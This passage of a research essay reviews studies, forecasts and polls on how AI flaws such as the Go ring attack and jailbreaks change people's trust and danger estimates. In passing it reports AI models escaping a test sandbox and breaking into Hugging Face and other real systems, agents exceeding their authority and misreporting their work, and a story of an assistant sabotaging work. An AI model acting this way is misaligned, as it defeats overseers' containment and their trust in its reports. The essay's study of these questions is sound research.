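To test this, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the adults 67%. ChatGPT's mistakes were about as common on easy problems as on hard ones, but the 911 participants who predicted its results expected more mistakes on the hard ones. On average, they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

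The next stage measured how people reacted to a mistake. About 800 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem. They then saw its answer to a different problem, which was easy or hard and right or wrong, and made their estimate again. Mistakes lowered the estimates, and easy mistakes lowered them more. For each extra percentage point of adults who had failed the problem, the fall was 0.076 points smaller. The easy and hard problems that ChatGPT got wrong differed in difficulty by about 68 points, so an easy mistake cost it roughly 5 points more than a hard one:

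68 × 0.076 ≈ 5

Difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT was right. The same calculation for correct answers gives a difference of about 13 points, so people were more impressed by success on a hard problem than put off by failure on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest one possible reason, which is that participants were predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem and may have thought another hard problem was better evidence.

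The ring attack on Go engines exploits an extreme case of AI failing at something people find easy, since even a novice can learn to avoid the mistake. A person who kept losing large groups this way would be a weak player, so someone who projects human difficulty onto KataGo will conclude that it is weak too. This may partly explain why Pelrine's win led some people to think AI was less capable than they had believed. However, the experiment did not involve Go, and people can reach that conclusion without projection. Kosoy, for example, argued from how slowly neural networks learn from their defeats.

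#### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction outside the laboratory, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. The answers came in pairs that other parents had already rated as equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a mistake a person would be more likely to make. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is as useless as a recommendation of baby food, but it is a more natural mistake.

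The stranger mistakes reduced participants' estimates of the accuracy of Dewey, the chatbot, by 80% more than the natural ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strangeness of a few errors discouraged some people from using a good tool.

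Projection can also make people trust AI too much. In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly assigned maths problems to a person or an AI system and saw whether the answer was right. The AI system solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. When the system had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People who had seen it beat humans at hard problems seem to have assumed it was also better at easy ones, and this kind of misplaced trust can cause accidents.

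### Whether easy mistakes change what people do

People who come to think less of a system don't always use it less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each of 577 US adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

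Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

Before collecting the data, the researchers registered five predictions, and three of them failed.

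| Prediction | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lead to lower bids | 27 cents after one error, 24 after three, 21 after five | Yes |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | 23 cents against 25, too close to tell from chance | No |
| The difference between easy and hard errors is larger after several errors than after one | About 1 cent after several, 2 cents after one | No |
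| Three easy errors are about as damaging as five hard ones, or worse | Bids were within the 5-cent margin set in advance | Yes |
| One easy error is about as damaging as three hard ones, or worse | Narrowly missed the same test | No |

This result is easier to reconcile with Dreyfuss and Raux's than it first appears. Anthis and colleagues also asked people how much they expected AI to improve their performance, and errors on easy tasks lowered those expectations more than errors on hard ones. The study was designed to detect a difference in bids of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed a real difference of 1 or 2 cents. Participants also saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, which made it easy to learn where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine with unusual weaknesses if they know what those weaknesses are, as they accept a calculator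 that can multiply but can't hold a conversation.

If that is right, a well-understood flaw should harm a system's reputation less than a mysterious one. Users of chess engines may be an example, since they know that a shallow search can mislead them, so they let the engine run longer.

The bids also fell surprisingly little, from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five. Someone who took the failure rate at face value and cared only about the average payoff would have bid 45 cents and then 25 cents. Participants may have bid less than 45 cents because they doubted their own ability to write instructions, but if that doubt explains the 27-cent bid, it should have reduced the last bid to about 15 cents. Ten diagrams are a small sample, so some caution was sensible, but an extreme version of algorithm aversion would predict that participants would abandon the tool after a few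 mistakes, and they did not.

### How quickly beliefs change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) also found slow revision of beliefs in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, and repeatedly reported how accurate they thought it was. Because the researchers had scripted the assistant's answers, they could compare each change of belief with the correct change under probability theory. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have.

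For example, suppose a user thinks an assistant is 80% accurate and holds this belief as firmly as if it had got eight out of ten answers right. After one more answer, which is wrong, the estimate should fall to

8 / 11 ≈ 73%

A user who adjusted only half as much would still estimate it at about 76%. The difference is small after a single mistake, but a user who reacts slowly to a long run of failures will keep trusting a bad system for some time.

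Beliefs also carried over from one task to another. When people finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher, they typically began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. A person who knows nothing about a system's travel advice might reasonably treat its performance on grammar as a weak clue, so Biswas and colleagues' expectation that a rational user would start afresh with each task seems too strict. Some of the link could come from people who are optimistic about AI in general and give high estimates whatever they see.

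This transfer matters when people learn of a flaw because most of them have no direct evidence of how well AI does the tasks that make it dangerous. Someone who hears that a program blundered at Go, or that a chatbot can't spell, may lower their estimate of what AI can do in biology or hacking. The experiment suggests that about a third of a change in opinion about one task might transfer to another, but it used only everyday tasks, all performed by a single assistant.

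#### Obvious mistakes

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether an error that seems obvious makes people ignore an AI system's next piece of advice (DGP stands for "data-generating process"). In the experiment, 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then indicated whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and participants could revise their estimate. The assistant was right about 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the participants' first judgements.

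Participants never learned the correct ages during the experiment, so Kovach and colleagues had to infer when someone thought the assistant had made an obvious mistake. They counted cases in which a participant was at least 90% sure of the answer, the assistant disagreed, and the participant barely changed their estimate. To exclude people who always ignored the assistant, they required that the participant had changed an estimate at least once before. They found 3,122 such cases.

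On the next photograph, participants revised their estimates only 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% after other photographs. It looks as if an obvious mistake halved the assistant's influence. But people who rarely revise their estimates also produce most of the cases in which somebody ignores the assistant. Imagine that half the participants revise 4% of the time and half revise 40% of the time, whatever the assistant has just done. If the stubborn half accounts for four-fifths of the apparent mistakes, the revision rate after a mistake will be

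(0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 40%) ≈ 11%

The rate after all other photographs will be about 23%. Those figures almost match the real ones, even though nobody in the example reacts to mistakes.

When Kovach and colleagues controlled for each participant's habits and the details of the photograph, the difference in revision rates shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. There was still a small effect on how far people moved towards the assistant's answer. One apparently obvious mistake therefore had little or no influence on how people treated the next piece of advice.

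Many participants did not treat the assistant's disagreement with them as a mistake. When they had given a person at most a 10% chance of being over 21 and the assistant disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. People can react to a flaw only if they trust their own judgement enough to recognise it. This doubt does not arise with the outcome of a Go game, because anyone can see who won.

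### From one system to AI in general

Longoni and colleagues studied whether people generalize from one system's failure to other systems. In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, they used stories about government agencies, many taken from real news reports. In one story, a disabled woman in Arkansas had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

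The average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person, a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is usually regarded as small to medium. The difference was nearly the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked in technology, so technical knowledge did not seem to reduce it.

Every group in these comparisons read about a failure, so it is hard to say how much the story itself changed people's minds. Participants might already have expected more errors from algorithms. A later study with 502 participants reduced this problem by telling everyone how often such calculations go wrong, and the difference was larger, at 0.55 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues trace the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. When they told participants that the systems in question had little in common, it disappeared.

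Benefit systems in different states may come from different suppliers, so the belief that a flaw in one also exists in the others is often wrong. It would have been more accurate for Go, where other engines shared KataGo's weakness.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) came closer to measuring beliefs about danger in *The AI Double Standard*. They gave 720 Americans a story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the others, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to do harmful things, such as break the law after an authority had told them not to.

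The average rating for chatbot assistants in general was 3.93 on a 1-to-7 scale after the sabotage story, compared with 2.74 after the neutral story. The rating for human assistants also rose, from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases could have been due to chance. In a second study, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AI systems or all humans. Participants still held the AI's behaviour against AI systems in general, but they did not hold the human's behaviour against humans in general.

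A rise of more than a point on a seven-point scale is a substantial effect for one short story. The question is also close to one of the conditions for loss of control, a system's propensity to act against the people in charge. But the story described intentional sabotage, which differs from most flaws found so far. KataGo was playing to win when it lost its ring of stones, and in a jailbreak the user is the one with bad intentions.

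### When the failure does no harm

The ring attack harmed nobody, and Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 is not known to have harmed anyone. Older research on risk explains why a harmless failure can still have a large effect on opinion. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people judge an accident by what it suggests about future risk as well as by the harm it causes. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can cause far more alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it damaged the whole industry.

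On this account, a lost board game could be more alarming than a serious fault in a familiar machine. But people do not always take a harmless failure as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in 2008 with a story about a space mission whose manager had taken a risk. Participants judged the manager almost as favourably when the mission escaped disaster only by luck as when nothing went wrong, and much more favourably than when the mission failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in each case.

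Four years later, working with Matthew Cronin, they found that the description of a near miss can reverse its effect. If people hear only that a storm left a house undamaged, they tend to feel safer and take more risks. If they also hear that a tree fell nearby, they are more likely to buy insurance.

None of these experiments concerned AI, but both kinds of description appeared in the public argument over Fable 5. Anthropic emphasised that the reported outputs were harmless, while officials emphasised what the technique might have unlocked. Two people reading about the same bypass could therefore have changed their estimates of danger in opposite directions.

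People also have to notice a failure before they can interpret it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied people who hand over long tasks to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. They identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, including agents exceeding the authority the user had given them and misreporting what they had done. They then showed examples to 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated most severe would also be the hardest to notice.

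Everyday experience could then make agents seem safer than they are. If severe and minor failures were equally common, but users noticed 20% of the severe ones and 80% of the minor ones, only a fifth of the failures they knew about would be severe. The survey was small and asked for opinions about examples, so it doesn't establish how often people miss such failures. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than users who hadn't did.

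### Trust is not the same as safety

Someone who trusts an AI system less after seeing it fail may think AI is either more dangerous or less dangerous. A participant who lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy by 10 points could be reasoning like Kosoy, who found weakness somewhat reassuring, or like FAR.AI, which worries about people relying on systems with hidden faults. The experiments on accuracy and use don't show which way a participant is reasoning.

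No published experiment seems to have shown people the ring attack or a real jailbreak and then measured how dangerous they thought AI was. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked 960 Americans which failures of generative AI they knew about and which risks they associated with them. Because the survey was done only once, it cannot show whether learning of a failure changes anyone's view of the risk.

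The nearest attempt at such an experiment comes from political messaging. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) first tested messages that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to persuade people that AI posed catastrophic risks. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing and conservatives did not. While the researchers were rewriting them, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and they used it in the second round. Because they also revised the messages between rounds, comparing the two would not isolate the effect of the incident.

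In the first round, respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) also found that policy views can move separately from perceived risk. In its experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, trying out generative AI did not increase the sense of personal risk and made attitudes to the technology more positive, yet it increased support for progressive social policies. If support for regulation changed after a flaw was discovered, that would therefore be poor evidence that people had changed their estimate of the danger.

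Researchers have measured beliefs about danger before and after other kinds of persuasion:

- At a Harvard talk and discussion about existential risk, the audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who already knew the subject well moved less.
- When researchers gave AI experts articles about safety, the experts became slightly more concerned, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the change was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.
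- In an earlier series of surveys, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share of people in favour of a six-month pause in training the most advanced models rose from 24% to 39% after they saw media coverage. It fell among those who saw a Fox News item.

The researchers in all three studies used arguments or news coverage instead of demonstrating a flaw. The Harvard audience had also chosen to attend, and nobody surveyed a similar group that hadn't heard the talk. But the results show that a short event can greatly change what newcomers say about danger, and that people who know the field are harder to persuade.

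A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch an amateur beat KataGo, to read about a jailbreak, or to read something unrelated to AI. They could then ask separately about accidents, misuse and loss of control, since a flaw may raise one estimate and lower another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

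2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For a small difference of 0.2 that is 392 in each group, or about 1,200 for all three, not many more than Dreyfuss and Raux recruited for their experiment on ChatGPT and maths problems.

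## Whether forecasts, expert surveys and opinion polls have moved

Nobody has run that experiment, but forecasters and pollsters have recorded what people think about AI for years. If flaws change many people's estimates of danger, those records might show a shift after three events: the first attack on KataGo became public in November 2022, news of Pelrine's wins broke in February 2023, and the US government suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. The records show almost no such shift, mainly because hardly anyone asked the same question shortly before and shortly after one of these events.

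### Forecasting platforms

No question on Metaculus, Manifold or Good Judgment Open is known to show a sudden change in the week of Pelrine's wins in February 2023, whether the question was about Go exploits, resistance to jailbreaks or AI catastrophe. These platforms combine many people's estimates of future events and keep a dated history of the combined figure, so a question about AI catastrophe that was open that week could show such a change.

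A lack of forecasting questions about the flaws is weak evidence that forecasters thought them unimportant. Someone has to think of a question before the event, and in Go people had asked when a program would win. The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave the program a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Few people would have thought to ask whether an amateur would later beat a stronger program.

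Forecasts of catastrophe might also move too little for anyone to notice. In the earlier example based on Kosoy's argument, the Go result lowered an estimate from 20% to about 17%. A forecaster who reasoned the same way but started at 2% would lower their estimate by only a third of a percentage point, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations in a platform's forecasts.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

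In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues directly asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI which future findings would change their estimates. They ran the project in April and May 2023, about two months after Pelrine's wins became news.

The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 "skeptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

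The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports forecasts from a group concerned about AI risk and a group of skeptics. The main question was "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?", meaning human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

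Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them cited policymakers' new attention to AI risk, two gave other reasons and one gave none. Nobody in this group mentioned a flaw in an AI system, although the Go result was recent news.

For each possible finding, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then worked out what each person should believe if it did not happen:

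estimate if not = (current estimate − chance of finding × estimate if it happens) / (1 − chance of finding)

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would then raise her estimate to 28%. If 2030 passes without this, she should lower it to

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 16%

The table gives each group's median answers for some of the findings, all by 2030. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

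| Finding | Concerned: chance of finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Skeptics: chance of finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that nobody can get to describe violence | 10% | 8% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 24% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan how to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
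| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 32% | 22% | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |

None of the findings concerned game engines. The one closest to jailbreaks is the model that never describes violence, whatever the user types, and still performs well at other tasks. Such a model would reassure the concerned group a great deal, but they thought it unlikely. Their answers imply a current estimate of

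(0.10 × 8%) + (0.90 × 24%) ≈ 22%

If a new jailbreak convinced someone with these beliefs that no such model would exist by 2030, their estimate would rise to only 24%. An ordinary jailbreak should raise it much less in this way, because they already expected models to have jailbreaks. Several concerned participants also said they cared less about the violence than about another part of the question, which required developers to show by "robust theoretical reasoning" that the model was secure. Being able to show this would mean researchers understood language models much better.

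The median skeptic would not react. One skeptic thought that AI experts underrate "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails", and someone with that view has little reason to be alarmed when a guardrail turns out to be imperfect.

The median skeptic said their estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, if METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group found that AI could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In the concerned group, some would worry more because dangerous AI had arrived sooner, while others would worry less because evaluators had caught the problem in time. Rosenberg and colleagues found that learning whether evaluators would find such abilities would bring the groups closer together than answering any other question, but they expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

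Both groups would be strongly influenced if people like themselves changed their minds. A flaw might therefore affect forecasters mainly through the experts they trust. If so, their estimates could move months after the discovery.

People may not react as they predict. Concerned participants mostly said that particular policies would change their estimates little, yet political attention was the most common reason they changed them during the project. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. Asked what their estimate would be after two increasingly deadly AI disasters, they gave a median of 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour.

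### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth survey ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It closed two days before the government ordered the restrictions on Fable 5, so it is a good record of opinion just before the suspension.

The survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

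| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Such errors are the kind of accident that worries FAR.AI. A flaw in a trusted system should matter more for forecasts of these smaller disasters than for forecasts of mass death.

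Experts also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count, because Fable 5 was already public.

No later survey by the panel seems to have repeated these questions, so there are no later answers to compare with the "before" reading. The Institute planned to devote the next survey to the benefits of AI.

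Another expert survey has the same limitation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. They placed dangerous capabilities among the sources of the five most severe harms expected over the next five years. The study was published on June 4, 2026, eight days before the suspension, but the experts had answered months earlier.

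Even a repeated survey would need identical wording to show whether beliefs had changed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises how the panel framed its scenarios for AI progress. It also points out that question wording changed people's estimates of existential risk in a 2023 survey by the Institute.

### Opinion polls in 2026

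In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and got into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, described in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins.

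By autumn, most Americans were worried about AI. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

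In the Quinnipiac poll, people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm than about AI itself threatening humans. Jailbreaks are most relevant to the first worry, but a single poll cannot show whether the Fable 5 affair had increased it.

MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

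These polls all came after the suspension and the first break-in disclosures. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the clearest comparison with an earlier date. In October 2026, 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

If each of the two polls had 1,000 respondents, a common size, the margin of error on the change would be about

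1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) ≈ 4 points

The rise would then probably be real, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. It also does not necessarily mean that people think AI is more dangerous.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In its poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is four times the change Navigator Research measured over ten months. A poll could therefore seem to show growing alarm just because it included more Democrats than the previous one.

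Differences in wording can also make opinion appear to change. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, but the percentages depended on the answer choices. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Comparing a poll like this with one that had no middle answer could suggest a large shift that never happened.

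### Why a change in the polls does not measure the effect of a flaw

Even two perfect polls would record only the total effect of everything that happened between them:

change in opinion = effect of flaws + effect of capability news + effect of everything else

A six-point rise between the two polls would fit two explanations equally well. Flaws may have added six points while nothing else had an effect, or news about capabilities may have added eight points and flaws taken away two, because some people found the failures reassuring.

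Between December 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic said its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release, the government suspended Fable 5, AI solved famous mathematical problems, and companies disclosed the break-ins. Ortutay and Sanders mention that heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and that data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. People who want more regulation may have been thinking about their jobs or their electricity bills.

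In November, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) described California's lawsuit against OpenAI, calls for a pause after the Hugging Face break-in, and an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared unreleased models because of their leaps in reasoning. The article appeared four days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a poll taken that week could not have separated the effects of these events.

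The Hugging Face break-in showed both that OpenAI had failed to contain its models and that the models could get into another company's systems. Better timing would not help a pollster tell which of these had frightened people. The ring attack is easier to interpret because it revealed a weakness without revealing any new ability, but it happened when few pollsters were asking about AI catastrophe.

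Researchers can better measure how news changes beliefs when a survey is already under way as the news breaks, because they can compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. If the Institute's ninth survey had stayed open for another ten days, it might have allowed this comparison for the suspension. The researchers would still have had to check that late respondents resembled early ones, since people who put off a survey may differ from those who answer at once.

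### How capability results compare

News about AI capabilities has changed forecasts more clearly. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On November 13, a week before the Riemann proof, Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

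Nobody seems to have announced a comparable change of forecast because of a Go exploit or a jailbreak. But Patel is one person, and people are more likely to announce a dramatic change of mind than a small change or none.

The expert panel gives a better idea of how much wider opinion shifted. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, participants rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

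Nine months of fast progress produced a real but modest shift in how important people who follow AI closely expect it to be. That importance could be good or bad, and the second survey closed before the biggest mathematical results.

Those results arrived much sooner than most experts had expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Within about a year of that report, AI had solved two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

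It is less clear that such results should change estimates of danger. In 2023, participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project said that their estimates would change little if AI solved a famous mathematical problem, and the concerned group's median was slightly lower on that assumption. Both groups already thought it close to 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. For them, success in mathematics may have been stronger evidence about when powerful AI would arrive than about whether it would.

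The panel's answers suggest that the timing matters too. Suppose a forecaster accepts the median expert's figures for 2100, a 2% risk of catastrophe with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and for simplicity considers only those two scenarios. If mathematical breakthroughs raised this person's probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, the estimated risk would go from

(0.25 × 10%) + (0.75 × 2%) = 4%

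to

(0.50 × 10%) + (0.50 × 2%) = 6%

The shift from 25% to 50% is invented, and no survey has yet measured how much the breakthroughs of 2026 changed experts' estimates of catastrophe. The two-point increase is about as large as the biggest increase a jailbreak could cause for the concerned group in the earlier calculation. But it raises this estimate by half, while a jailbreak would raise the concerned group's estimate by less than a tenth.

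## How far a flaw should move an estimate of danger

Polls and forecasts can show whether people changed their estimates of danger after learning of a flaw, but not whether they should have. To judge that, it helps to write down everything the answer depends on, as the calculation below does for an imaginary AI system. All its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities.

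### One search and two dangers

Suppose an AI system has done excellent work so far, and researchers are about to make a determined search for an exploit. Consider three hypotheses about the system:

- It is robustly competent. It has few weaknesses that anyone could find.
- It is competent with hidden gaps. It does just as well in ordinary use but fails badly in rare situations that an opponent can create.
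- It is shallow. It does well in familiar situations and fails in most others.

| | Robust | Hidden gaps | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the search finds an exploit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Accident danger | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Loss-of-control danger | 10% | 3% | 0% |

A system with hidden gaps poses the greatest danger of accidents, because people trust it and don't see the failure coming. A shallow system fails more often, but its users soon learn to check its work. The danger of losing control is greatest with a robust system, which would be the hardest to stop. For simplicity, the example assumes that a shallow system poses no danger of losing control.

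The overall chance that the search succeeds is

(0.3 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.06 + 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.70

If it does succeed, each hypothesis gets its share of that total:

robust: 0.06 / 0.70 ≈ 0.09

hidden gaps: 0.54 / 0.70 ≈ 0.77

shallow: 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14

Accident danger is the average of the three accident figures, weighted by these probabilities. Before the search it is

(0.3 × 5%) + (0.6 × 20%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 14.5%

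and after the find it is

(0.086 × 5%) + (0.771 × 20%) + (0.143 × 10%) ≈ 17.3%

The same method gives a loss-of-control danger of 4.8% before the search and about 3.2% after it. The discovery lowered this estimate but raised the estimate of the first danger, because it made a robust system much less probable and hidden gaps more probable.

Two people could accept every number here and still disagree about whether the discovery is good news. Someone who worries about accidents in hospitals and power grids would call it bad news, as FAR.AI did with the ring attack, while someone who worries about AI escaping human control might be relieved, as Kosoy was. Combining the two dangers into a single figure requires judging how bad each harm is. With these numbers, the discovery lowers the total expected harm if losing control would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as an accident, and raises it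 otherwise.

The estimate of accident danger rises whenever hidden gaps make accidents at least as likely as robustness does, so the rise doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The fall in loss-of-control danger depends on them more. If a system with hidden gaps had a loss-of-control danger above 12.5% instead of 3%, finding the flaw would raise that estimate too. Someone might choose such a figure for a system that supervises other AI systems, which could exploit its blind spots.

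The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008) that evidence is objective only if the likelihoods behind it are. The likelihoods in these calculations are one person's guesses, so the result shows only what someone with those guesses should believe. Two people whose guesses differ can use the calculation to find which guess they disagree about, but not to settle the dispute.

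### If the search had found nothing

In this example, the search has a 30% chance of finding nothing. If it found nothing, the probabilities would become 0.8 for robust, 0.2 for hidden gaps and 0 for shallow. Accident danger would fall to 8%, and loss-of-control danger would rise to 8.6%.

Both estimates move in the opposite direction from before, and they have to. Weighted by how likely each result is, the possible estimates average out to the original ones:

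accidents: (0.7 × 17.3%) + (0.3 × 8.0%) ≈ 14.5%

loss of control: (0.7 × 3.2%) + (0.3 × 8.6%) ≈ 4.8%

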